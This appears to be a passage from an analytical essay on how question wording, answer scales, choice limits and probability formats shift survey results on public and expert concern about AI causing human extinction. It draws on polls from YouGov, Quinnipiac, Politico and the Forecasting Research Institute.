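Neither comparison is a proper experiment. In Britain, the closed poll came a year before the open one, so if awareness of AI grew in between, the true effect of the list was larger than it looks. In America, the open survey was later, when mentions of AI were rising. Its sample was also small and apparently unweighted, so I would trust the British pair more. Giving half of one sample the list and the other half three empty boxes, on the same day, would settle the matter cheaply.

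### Removing the limit on choices

In April 2023, 46% of YouGov's respondents said they were concerned about AI ending the human race, but they did not have to choose between AI and anything else. That same month, 12% of the Observatory's respondents named AI. If mentioning AI in the question would have doubled the Observatory's figure, as it roughly did in Britain, that would explain about 12 of the 34 points between the two surveys. Most of the remaining gap would then come from letting people express concern about more than one thing.

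YouGov's list asked which causes were most likely, while its rating question asked about concern, but this difference seems to matter less. In the 2023 poll, which set no limit for either question, almost as many people thought AI likely to end humanity (44%) as were concerned about it. But AI fell from fifth of nine causes on concern to seventh on likelihood, because an act of God and an asteroid impact moved ahead of it.

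Six causes appear in both of YouGov's American polls, with slight differences in wording.

| Cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned, April 2023 | Among up to three most likely, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| AI | 46% | 16% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 22% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

Concern about aliens almost disappears when people have only three choices, which suggests that most people who expressed it were just being polite when asked. AI keeps about a third of its share, a smaller proportion than any other serious threat, and falls behind asteroids. The polls are more than two years apart, but the pattern fits a concern about AI that is real for some people and shallow for many others.

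The rating has also barely moved. In the spring of 2026, YouGov (2026) found 45% concerned about AI ending the human race, 18% of them very concerned, almost the same as in 2023. Over roughly the same period, the share of people who named AI unprompted doubled in the Observatory's surveys. So the rating question was already measuring a readiness to worry in 2023, when few people would have raised the subject themselves. It is a poor guide to how often people think about the risk, and a pollster relying on it alone would have missed the rise in unprompted mentions.

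Leaving AI out of the rating question makes little difference either. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons, so this isn't a clean test of the effect of naming AI. Two questions that both name AI can also give very different results. The 73% in the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026 was for a threat to human survival, a weaker claim than the end of the human race, and came after the summer's news.

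Concern may have changed within groups even though the total held steady. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023 and 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Naming AI can't explain why concern rose only among liberals, since both groups saw the name each time. Liberals may have come to believe more in the danger, or they may be using the question to express a broader dislike of AI and the companies behind it.

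The political difference is reversed on the three-choice list. In August 2025, 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans picked AI. That gap could partly be chance, but the limit on choices is also a good explanation. Climate change was picked by 56% of Democrats and only 12% of Republicans, and Democrats were also much more likely to pick a pandemic, which left them fewer choices for AI. Rethink Priorities suspected the same effect in Britain, where supporters of the right-wing party Reform tended to be the most likely to name AI and among the less likely to name climate change. A party gap in how often people pick AI from a limited list may therefore reflect different levels of concern about climate change rather than about AI.

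Age differences are much more consistent across the two formats. Adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned in 2023 (60% to 30%) and nearly twice as likely to pick AI from the list in 2025 (21% to 11%). People who used AI tools somewhat or very often were also more concerned in 2023 than people who never did (63% to 37%). If respondents were simply inventing a worry when YouGov named it, one would expect more concern among those who knew least about AI. Age may explain some of the gap between users and non-users, since young people are more likely to use the tools.

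### Which risks the lists include

Most closed questions about AI don't mention extinction. The lists below come from recent surveys, and the last column gives the result for AI itself or for the item closest to catastrophic risk.

| Survey | What people answered | Extinction or loss of control included? | Highest result | AI or nearest item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, spring 2026 | Concern about 15 possible results of AI | Neither | Deepfakes, 63% very concerned | Decline of human oversight, 57%, second |
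| Annenberg, US, February to July 2026 | AI's impact on 13 areas over ten years | Neither | Privacy and data security, 69% negative | None |
| YouGov, US, August 2025 | AI's impact so far on 17 areas | Neither | Job security, 58% negative | International peace and security, 36% |
| YouGov, US, August 2025 | Up to three of 11 causes of extinction | Extinction | Nuclear war, 55% | AI, 16%, fifth |
| YouGov, Britain, 2023 | Up to three causes of extinction | Extinction | Nuclear war, 55% | AI, 17%, joint fifth |

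The wording of a question can exclude catastrophe before any answer options are chosen. In August 2025 YouGov asked what impact AI "has had" on each area, which leaves out disasters that haven't happened. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the next ten years. Its thirteen areas include household utility costs, the creative arts and children's safety online, but not human survival, which Annenberg could have added. Annenberg asked about some areas in the spring and others in the summer, and warns against reading the results as a single ranking.

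YouGov's spring 2026 survey gives the best evidence on what is missed through such omissions, because it asked about extinction separately, with the same choice of answers. Each respondent rated ten of the 15 listed results. Even for the least worrying, the reinforcement of social biases, 65% were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 45% for extinction. Only 18% were very concerned about extinction, less than half the lowest share for any listed result. Extinction would have ranked last by a wide margin had it been on the list, so leaving it off did not conceal a leading public fear.

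People evidently distinguish between dangers they find credible and ones they don't, even when the pollster names both. Between 7% and 16% of respondents were unconcerned about each of the listed results, compared with 38% for extinction.

"A decline of human oversight in decision-making" came second on YouGov's list, with 57% very concerned and another 23% somewhat concerned. That wording covers both a bank's software turning down a loan and AI systems that nobody can stop, and some respondents were probably thinking of the first and others of the second. The case that polls understate concern about catastrophic risk is stronger for loss of control than for extinction, because a milder form of loss of control ranks high and pollsters seldom ask about loss of control itself.

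General questions about AI don't show which risks people have in mind. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% held that view in an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, but they could have been thinking of jobs, deepfakes or the end of the world. Asking whether AI will be bad overall is also a poor substitute for asking about extinction. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. But in 2023, YouGov found that heavier users were more worried about extinction.

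Open conversations can turn up concerns that list writers overlook. When YouGov had an AI interviewer talk to Americans about AI, 32% discussed corporate responsibility, a theme that included developers' motives and whether they explain the limits of their systems. YouGov's 15-item list covers the power of technology companies but not whether people believe what those companies tell them.

### AI among the country's problems

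The Observatory's open question still gives respondents a large hint, since it tells them to think about extinction. Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country gives no hint about AI or extinction. Gallup was still asking it in the traditional wording in July 2026 (Gallup, 2026). The table of answers in *Most Important Problem* has no separate category for AI, and the nearest is "Advancement of computers/technology", at 1%.

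That 1% may exclude some people who had AI in mind. A coder could reasonably file "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment, and a complaint about deepfakes under the media or dishonesty in politics. Fear of losing control over AI doesn't clearly fit any category except technology, so if many people were naming it, that category would probably be bigger.

In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, a share probably raised by allowing a second choice. Neither this result nor Gallup's contradicts the Observatory's 34%, because people asked about the country today rarely mention global threats. Over half of Americans pick nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction, but presumably few would call it the country's main problem in an ordinary month. Gallup's figure is good evidence that AI has little weight in everyday politics, but a legislator can't use it to judge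 whether voters would want precautions against a catastrophe, because Gallup didn't ask about that.

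## Asking for the probability of extinction

Someone who says they are concerned about extinction may think it almost certain or very unlikely. To find out which, some researchers ask for a probability, either as a number or in words such as "very likely". Two ways of asking for a number have produced answers that differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands, even though a number looks more exact than "somewhat concerned".

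### Why small probabilities are difficult

Few people ever need to tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, suggests that people get their sense of probability from ordinary life, where most events are fairly common. One of his examples is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a New York Times journalist asked her how likely AI was to cause human extinction, she wanted to take an optimistic view and said about 15%.

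People also tend to round percentages to familiar numbers such as 1, 5, 10 or 50. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 would have to write 0.01%. If they round down, they get zero, and if they round up to 1%, their answer is a hundred times too high.

An answer of 50% can mean "I don't know". If a tenth of respondents use it that way and everyone else says 1%, the average is 5.9% (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 1), while the median, the middle answer when all are put in order, is still 1%. Some researchers try to prevent this by explaining the scale. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed AI researchers and the public about when AI might have experiences of its own, defined 50% in its survey instructions as "equally likely as unlikely". That helps people who misunderstand the scale, but someone with no idea still has to give an answer.

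People overestimate small quantities even when a true figure exists. *Some notes on probability judgement* (Navarro, 2025) uses YouGov data in which Americans guessed the size of various groups. The median guesses were that 12% of Americans are transgender and 10% have household incomes above $1 million. The true figure is about 1% for the first group and rounds to zero for the second. Guessing the size of a group differs from predicting an event, but if people guess 12% when the true figure is 1%, someone who answers 5% for extinction may believe the probability is much lower.

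In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Avital Morris (2023) writes that in most situations people treat a very unlikely event as if it couldn't happen, but give it too much weight once somebody asks them to think about it. So a pollster who asks about extinction may raise the estimate just by asking, and no wording can fully avoid that.

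### The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

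For comparison, the institute put similar questions to 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates. Karger first wondered what the tournament had added, since "we could have just asked random people on the internet."

The institute then surveyed the same group again using a different method. It gave them ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning during one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), before asking them to fill in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

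| Who answered, and how | Extinction by 2100, any cause (median) | Extinction by 2100, caused by AI (median) |
|---|---|---|
| College graduates, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, "1 in X" with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% |

The first estimate is 750,000 times the second for extinction from any cause (0.05 × 15,000,000) and 600,000 times the second for extinction from AI. With a world population of 8 billion, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. The same group of people gave both estimates, but a government would reach very different conclusions about how much to spend on prevention depending on which one it used.

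The institute changed the examples and the format together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Asking a second time may also have affected the answers, since people can take it as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

In a follow-up, the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, and several respondents gave the lowest probability still on it. This suggests anchoring, in which people base an estimate on a number they have just seen. Karger said these respondents may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may just be trying to say that the risk is tiny. If the second explanation is right, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million should be read as a literal estimate.

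The format can also matter by itself. In three experiments, Denes-Raj et al. found that people judge an unlikely event as less likely when the odds are in small numbers, such as 1 in 20, than when they are in larger ones, such as 10 in 200. But this bias would probably have raised the institute's second set of answers. If 1 in 20 feels smaller than 5 in 100, people need to give a higher probability in the "1 in X" format to express the same feeling. A reader of the institute's announcement suggested, more convincingly, that people mostly see odds used for very rare events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages used for things like elections. The reader expected odds to produce lower answers even with hardly any examples.

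Another reader thought the examples mattered more than the format and proposed a test. One group would see rare events written as percentages, such as being struck by lightning (0.0003%), and another would see common events written as odds, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6). If the first group gave lower estimates, the examples would be the stronger influence.

The lower figures are not necessarily the true ones. Examples can also correct an estimate upwards, as Karger showed during the interview by asking the host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million, then changed her answer to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. Karger said the answer was around 1 in 50,000. This is only one person's response, and researchers can look up the death rate from stings, unlike the probability of extinction.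 *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* notes that earlier systematic studies of risk ladders, or lists of comparison risks, had looked only at using them to inform people about risks, not to ask for estimates.

The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes hardly changed between the two methods. It was 40% when people gave percentages and 50% when they gave odds. For superforecasters it was 38%, and for experts 50%. These ratios are rough, because respondents may have given similar numbers to every threat, but they suggest that people's comparisons between risks stay about the same under a change of method that makes the absolute numbers almost meaningless.

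Surveys can disagree even when they all use percentages. In an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. The median answer was about 15%, more than seven times the college graduates' 2%, but the samples differed, so wording may not be the cause. The most common answer in the Rethink Priorities survey was about 1%, so a reporter could use the same survey to call either 1% or 15% the typical American's view.

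### Whether experts are as easily moved

The institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview. In the discussion under its announcement, an employee, speaking personally, said they expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts had already thought through their views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that a much smaller effect would still matter. If asking for odds lowered experts' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, a median of 2% would become 1 in 50,000, and far fewer people would cite it as a reason for alarm.

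The superforecasters, at least, were willing to use very small numbers. Their median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. So their 0.38% for 2100 probably isn't the result of confining themselves to whole percentages.

Critics have also suggested that the experts anchored on earlier estimates. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven, four of which were 5%, close to the experts' eventual 3%. But the superforecasters had access to the same material and gave an estimate about eight times lower, so the list cannot explain the gap between the groups, though it may have raised both estimates.

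Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuading others, did not materially change either side's views. This shows that the disagreement was real, but people who are not persuaded by argument can still give a different number when the format changes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates the tournament's short-term predictions on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. The public's 2% estimate for AI extinction therefore shouldn't carry the same weight as the experts' and superforecasters' estimates just because it lies between them.

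The check doesn't support the superforecasters' lower estimate either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. Their error on mathematics doesn't prove them wrong about extinction, but it is a reason not to treat their 0.38% estimate as sober and the 3% estimate as alarmist.

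The two groups were much closer on priorities. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both gave AI the largest share, even though their probabilities differed by a factor of eight. A question about priorities may be more useful for policy than one about probability.

The institute has been looking for better ways to ask about the probability of extinction. Karger described a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on how people forecast unlikely events. Researchers can check answers about deaths from lightning or falling fridges against records, then use the most accurate methods to ask about extinction. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some methods are more accurate than others, though Karger did not know whether this finding would hold up. Morris also mentions asking people only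 whether a risk is higher or lower than that of, for example, a lightning strike. This seems promising for the general public because it doesn't require anyone to produce a number.

### How AI Impacts worded its questions

The 5% median from the 2023 AI Impacts survey is probably the best-known expert figure. AI Impacts randomly divided the 2,778 researchers between differently worded questions about extinction, though the 5% is often reported as the answer of all of them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the details for one version, which asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". It received 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave high numbers, and some of them may have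 written 50% because they had no better estimate.

A second version asked about the same outcome caused by humans being unable to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. These answers are inconsistent, since loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Like YouGov's respondents, who were more worried about nuclear weapons ending humanity than about humanity ending from any cause, the researchers seem to have found the more specific story more convincing. A third version added a limit of 100 years, and the median was 5% again, although a time limit should either lower the estimate or leave it unchanged.

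Rounding may explain part of the doubling in the second version. If most people choose from 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, few will answer 7%, so the median can stay at 5% through a real change in opinion and then jump to 10% after a small one. The difference between the groups is still a reason not to quote 5% as the view of AI researchers without saying what the question was.

AI Impacts found another effect when it asked researchers how soon AI would reach various abilities. Some gave the probability of reaching them by certain years, and others gave the year in which the probability would reach a certain level. The answers for fixed years tended to imply later dates, even though both forms measure the same belief. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* also split its respondents between the two forms.

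These answers are still good evidence about wording, but they are three years old, and AI has advanced so much since then that they reveal little about what researchers think today. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares put the first question to a very different audience, people attending a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that advanced AI will kill everyone. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered both before and after the talk. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

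Most of the gap between this audience and the AI researchers surely comes from who chose to attend. But Kestin and Soares also changed the question, asking people to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, and replaced the blank space with seven ranges. Only one range covered anything under 5%. All the AI medians in the table above, from 3% down to 1 in 30 million, would have fallen in that range, and someone looking at the list could easily conclude that a moderate answer was somewhere near the middle.

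The talk had the most effect on newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. This is consistent with the idea that people with settled views are harder to persuade, although ten people are too few to prove it. The newcomers were also responding to a speaker's argument, not to a change in the survey's format.

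### Words and time limits

Many pollsters offer words instead of numbers, which makes their questions easier to answer but the answers harder to interpret. In the interview with Karger, Rodriguez asked what people mean when they say AI risk is high. They could mean 2%, which is high for a disaster of that size, or 40%, and Rodriguez's own first thought was 80%. Respondents who choose the same word can therefore have odds in mind that differ by a factor of 40, and those who agree on the odds can choose different words.

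Answers also depend on the time limit in the question. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, thought that some of the 44% who told YouGov that AI was likely to end the human race might have been thinking of the very distant future. In their Rethink Priorities poll, 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to do so within ten years, and 22% within fifty. For both periods, a majority chose "not at all likely" or "slightly likely", and "not at all likely" was the most common answer.

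The increase from 9% to 22% is reasonable. A 10% chance in each decade compounds to 41% over fifty years (1 − 0.9⁵), so the same person could sensibly call the risk slight over one decade and moderate over five.

Asking about a longer period can make sceptics sound worried. In another of the institute's projects, forecasters sceptical of AI risk put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.1%. The same group put the chance over the next 1,000 years at 30%, close to the 40% given by forecasters worried about AI. The second question covered more outcomes, including the death of half of humanity, but the longer period was probably the main reason for the difference. Such a sceptic could without contradiction answer "not at all likely" to Elsey and Moss's ten-year question and "somewhat likely" to YouGov's.

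### Politico's poll of September 2026

The most widely reported recent result comes from an online poll of 2,064 American adults that the London firm Public First conducted for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the shares for the three highest answers. The Russian state news agency Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) gives the rest in Chinese, so the labels for the lower answers are translations.

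| Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Share |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% |
| Significant | 20% |
| Moderate | 26% |
| Small | 15% |
| None | 7% |
| No answer | 15% |

The headline figure of 63% who saw at least a moderate risk is the sum of the first three rows. It includes the 26% who chose "moderate". Without them the total is 37%, or 44% of those who gave an answer. Whether a majority of Americans see a serious risk that AI will destroy humanity therefore depends on what the people who chose "moderate" meant by it.

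Respondents had little guidance on how to answer. The scale combines "almost certain", which describes probability, with "significant" and "moderate", which could also describe how bad the outcome would be. The question was about what AI "could" do, apparently with no time limit. Sputnik mentions that, in the same week, two Anthropic employees put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10%. A respondent who shared that estimate could have chosen "significant", "moderate" or even "small".

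The poll also shows that the answers are meaningful. 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk, although Trump had played down such fears. One would expect a much larger gap if people were just repeating their party's position. Only 7% of respondents ruled the danger out, while 78% chose one of the four answers that admit some risk.

But not everyone who saw a moderate risk wanted AI development to stop. When Public First offered a choice between pausing because AI is already good enough and continuing because of the benefits, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. So at least 15% of respondents (63 − 48) saw a moderate or greater risk of AI destroying humanity but did not choose a pause. Some of them may doubt that a pause would work, or may have used "moderate" to mean a chance they could accept. Landymore's word "terrified" would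 fairly describe the 17% who thought this outcome almost certain, if they meant it literally. However, careless respondents in online polls inflate extreme answers like this one the most.

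## Middle answers, rankings and forced choices

On Politico's scale, people rated one danger by itself. Many pollsters ask for a comparison instead, such as whether AI will do more harm than good, which of two dangers is worse, or what people would give up for safety. A person can look alarmed in one format and fairly relaxed in another without changing their opinions.

### What a middle answer does

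In November 2026, Roser compared five American surveys with random samples that asked, in different ways, whether people saw AI as good or bad.

| Survey, 2026 | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 3,488 | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life, or both equally? | 52% more concerned, 37% both equally, 9% more excited |
| Gallup, May | 3,270 | Does AI do more harm or more good? (middle answer offered) | 9% more good, a larger share more harm |
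| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | 55% more harm, 34% more good, 11% no opinion |
| Annenberg, June–July | 1,320 | Will AI's impact on the US over ten years be positive, negative or equal? | 39% negative, 35% equal, 18% positive, 8% not sure |
| Ipsos, October | 2,545 | Is AI good or bad for society? | More bad than good; 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |

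Over a third of respondents chose the middle answer in the Pew and Annenberg surveys. The Quinnipiac University Poll didn't offer one, and 34% of its respondents gave the positive answer, nearly four times the share in Pew's survey. The questions aren't equivalent, because Pew asked about feelings and Quinnipiac asked about effects, but the middle answer probably accounts for much of the difference.

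Offering a middle answer can also make opinion look more lopsided. Annenberg's negative and positive shares are each 16 points lower than Quinnipiac's, and the gap between them is 21 points in both surveys. But 16 points is nearly half of Quinnipiac's positive share and less than a third of its negative share, so the ratio of negative to positive answers is 1.6 to 1 in Quinnipiac's survey and 2.2 to 1 in Annenberg's. In Pew's survey it is almost 6 to 1, partly because of the format.

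Pew's own trend is better evidence that opinion has soured. When Pew first asked the question in November 2021, with the same three answers, the ratio was about 2 to 1. Pew has since changed the introduction, which in 2021 defined AI and called it "artificial intelligence computer programs", but that seems too small a change to explain such a large shift.

Some of the people in the middle have mixed feelings. In March 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll asked people to rate their excitement and concern separately. Of those polled, 80% were concerned and 35% were excited, so at least 15% must have been both (80 + 35 − 100). Interviewers asked about excitement first, so earlier questions about dangers can't explain the 80%.

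The label on the middle answer may matter too. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, 19% chose the middle answer, "totally neutral", about half the share who told Pew they were equally concerned and excited. Respondents with mild views could instead say they leaned "somewhat" to one side. Overall, 56% were concerned and 18% excited, but the question set excitement about AI's growth against concern about "the risks", wording that implies there are risks.

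"Concerned" also covers a lot of fairly mild feeling. About a week after Quinnipiac finished interviewing, YouGov asked 1,099 citizens to tick every word that described how they felt about advances in AI. Of these, 47% ticked "concerned", far below Quinnipiac's 80%, and 54% ticked "cautious". Many people will probably tell a pollster they are somewhat concerned, but wouldn't choose that word if offered one that fit better.

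### Why the balance stays negative

The negative balance in all five surveys doesn't seem to come from people with no real opinion choosing whatever sounds careful, since that should produce a similar balance on every question about AI. Using the same answer options as in its general question, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% a negative one. Quinnipiac's respondents split almost evenly on health care, with 45% expecting more harm and 43% more good.

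People also gave Annenberg fairly stable answers. It asked the same people about AI's impact on the country in the spring and again in the summer, and the correlation between their two answers was 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept the same relative positions, and 0 would mean that their first answers didn't help predict their second. The correlation would have been much lower if people had been inventing an answer each time.

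However, the balance wasn't negative among Annenberg's heavy users, who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month. Of these users, 29% expected a positive impact and 29% a negative one.

Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Quinnipiac University Poll respondents who said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Most of that rise was matched by a 7-point fall in the share with no opinion, while the share expecting more good fell by only 4 points. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after two years of improvement, with the largest change among young adults.

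### One sample, several formats

When results differ between surveys, it is never certain whether the format or the sample caused the difference. The Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026 partly avoids this problem because the same people answered questions in several formats.

When respondents rated a single danger, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. When they had to choose which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% had no opinion.

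So at least 40% of Americans (73 − 33) were concerned about human survival but did not choose autonomous agents as the greater worry. These answers are consistent. Suppose everyone's worry about misuse was 8 out of 10 and their worry about autonomous agents was 7. They would all say they were concerned about agents, but none would choose agents over misuse. A forced choice shows which worry is greater, but not by how much, or whether either is large. More people chose misuse, but each of them may have been only slightly more worried about it, so O'Neill's summary that Americans were "much more worried" about misuse goes further than the answers support.

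The two questions also cover different things. Human misuse of AI can be catastrophic too, so the 33% is a poor estimate of how many people fear extinction, and the 52% may include people who fear it a great deal.

A third is also a large share of the public to choose a danger that hardly anyone has experienced over everything that criminals, terrorists and governments might do with AI. The poll followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, so the share may have been lower a few months earlier.

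Quinnipiac then gave people four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. Of those surveyed, 30% said companies should stop work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion.

Together, these answers are some of the best evidence that people who say they are concerned about survival aren't just being polite. 73% were concerned and 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, so at least half of Americans (73 + 77 − 100) gave both answers. Some of them may want to slow AI down to protect jobs, so this doesn't prove that fear of extinction is the reason. At least 43% were concerned about survival but didn't choose to have companies stop, even temporarily.

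Most people also supported safety rules when the question mentioned a drawback. In the same poll, 91% thought it important for the country to establish "guardrails" for AI, a vague term, while 86% favoured requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" and 9% were against. But a delay is a drawback only to people who want AI sooner, and most respondents wanted companies to slow down anyway.

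### "Too fast", "slow down" and "stop"

Other pollsters ask people to judge the present pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in late September 2026. In that survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast, about a quarter said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The share saying "too fast" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

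In *To AI or Not To AI?*, Bevan (2026) cites a Fox News poll in which six in ten voters said AI was advancing "too quickly" and one in three said "about the right pace". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same share for "too quickly", 63%, from about the same time, in February. But Pew also offered "not sure", which 16% chose, and only 19% said the pace was right and 2% too slow. People without a view seem to say "about right" when they have no better option, and hardly any of them seem to say "too quickly". If so, leaving out "not sure" makes the public look more content with the pace than it is.

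Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports the highest figure, 71%, from an *Economist*/YouGov poll that May, which used an opt-in panel. All these results are close for polls by different organisations, which suggests that "too fast" is one of the more robust findings on AI. But the question is easy to confuse with one about expectations. In March, 51% told Quinnipiac University Poll that AI was developing faster than they had expected, an answer that someone who welcomed the pace could also give.

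In September, 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, while 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. The two polls came out within about a week of each other. One possible reason for the 13-point gap is that slowing down looks moderate next to stopping, but in AP-NORC's question the moderate answer was "about right".

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concluded from its own September poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. That fits Quinnipiac's result, but support for stopping depends heavily on what else people can choose. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two-thirds of respondents supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, and nearly three-quarters of the same sample supported slow, heavily regulated development. Those shares total well over 100%, so many people must have supported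 both, although a company can't pause and develop slowly at the same time.

| Poll | Alternative to stopping or pausing | Share for stopping or pausing |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | None; people rated the pause by itself | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No regulation | 63% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Continuing because of the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Slowing down, or either of two other options | 30% |
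| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |

The exact policy varies between these five polls, but it is always temporary or conditional. The two results from the AI Policy Institute are the most useful because they come from one survey and concern the same kind of ban, which would apply to systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Support was three times as high when the alternative was no regulation as when it was mandatory standards.

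Those answers are consistent too. In a third pairing, standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%. A voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least will choose the ban over no regulation but standards over the ban. If everyone answered both questions about the ban, at least 42% of voters (63 − 21) chose it over no regulation but not over standards. A campaigner could truthfully say that 63% of voters want to ban more powerful AI, and an opponent could truthfully say that only 21% do, so neither figure means much without the alternative voters were offered.

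AIPI is an advocacy group, and its survey used an opt-in sample. The option for no regulation put all responsibility for illegal activity on users, which may have made it less attractive. Concern in the survey rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those over 65, whereas in Annenberg's random sample adults under 30 were the most negative about AI's impact and those over 65 the least. The two surveys asked different questions, but the mismatch is still a reason to trust the comparison between pairings more than any single percentage.

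### Safety against China

Politicians who oppose strict rules on AI often argue that such rules would hand the lead to China. Change Research, a polling firm, put that argument to 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it, even with that risk. A majority had also preferred stricter rules in March 2025, when the trade-off was that American companies would become less competitive globally.

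*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a wider margin in a Fox News poll, with eight in ten voters favouring a careful approach that would manage potential risks and two in ten wanting rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Trade-offs that don't mention China produce similar results. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted them to move quickly, even if that led to mistakes.

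Few people would choose an option that mentions mistakes, and "careful" sounds more appealing than "rapid". Almost nobody in these two polls is recorded as undecided, so the 77% and the eight in ten must include people who had never thought about the issue. Still, forcing a choice doesn't by itself produce such a wide margin. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, describes a later Fox News poll in which 80% put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. The same voters split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act alone.

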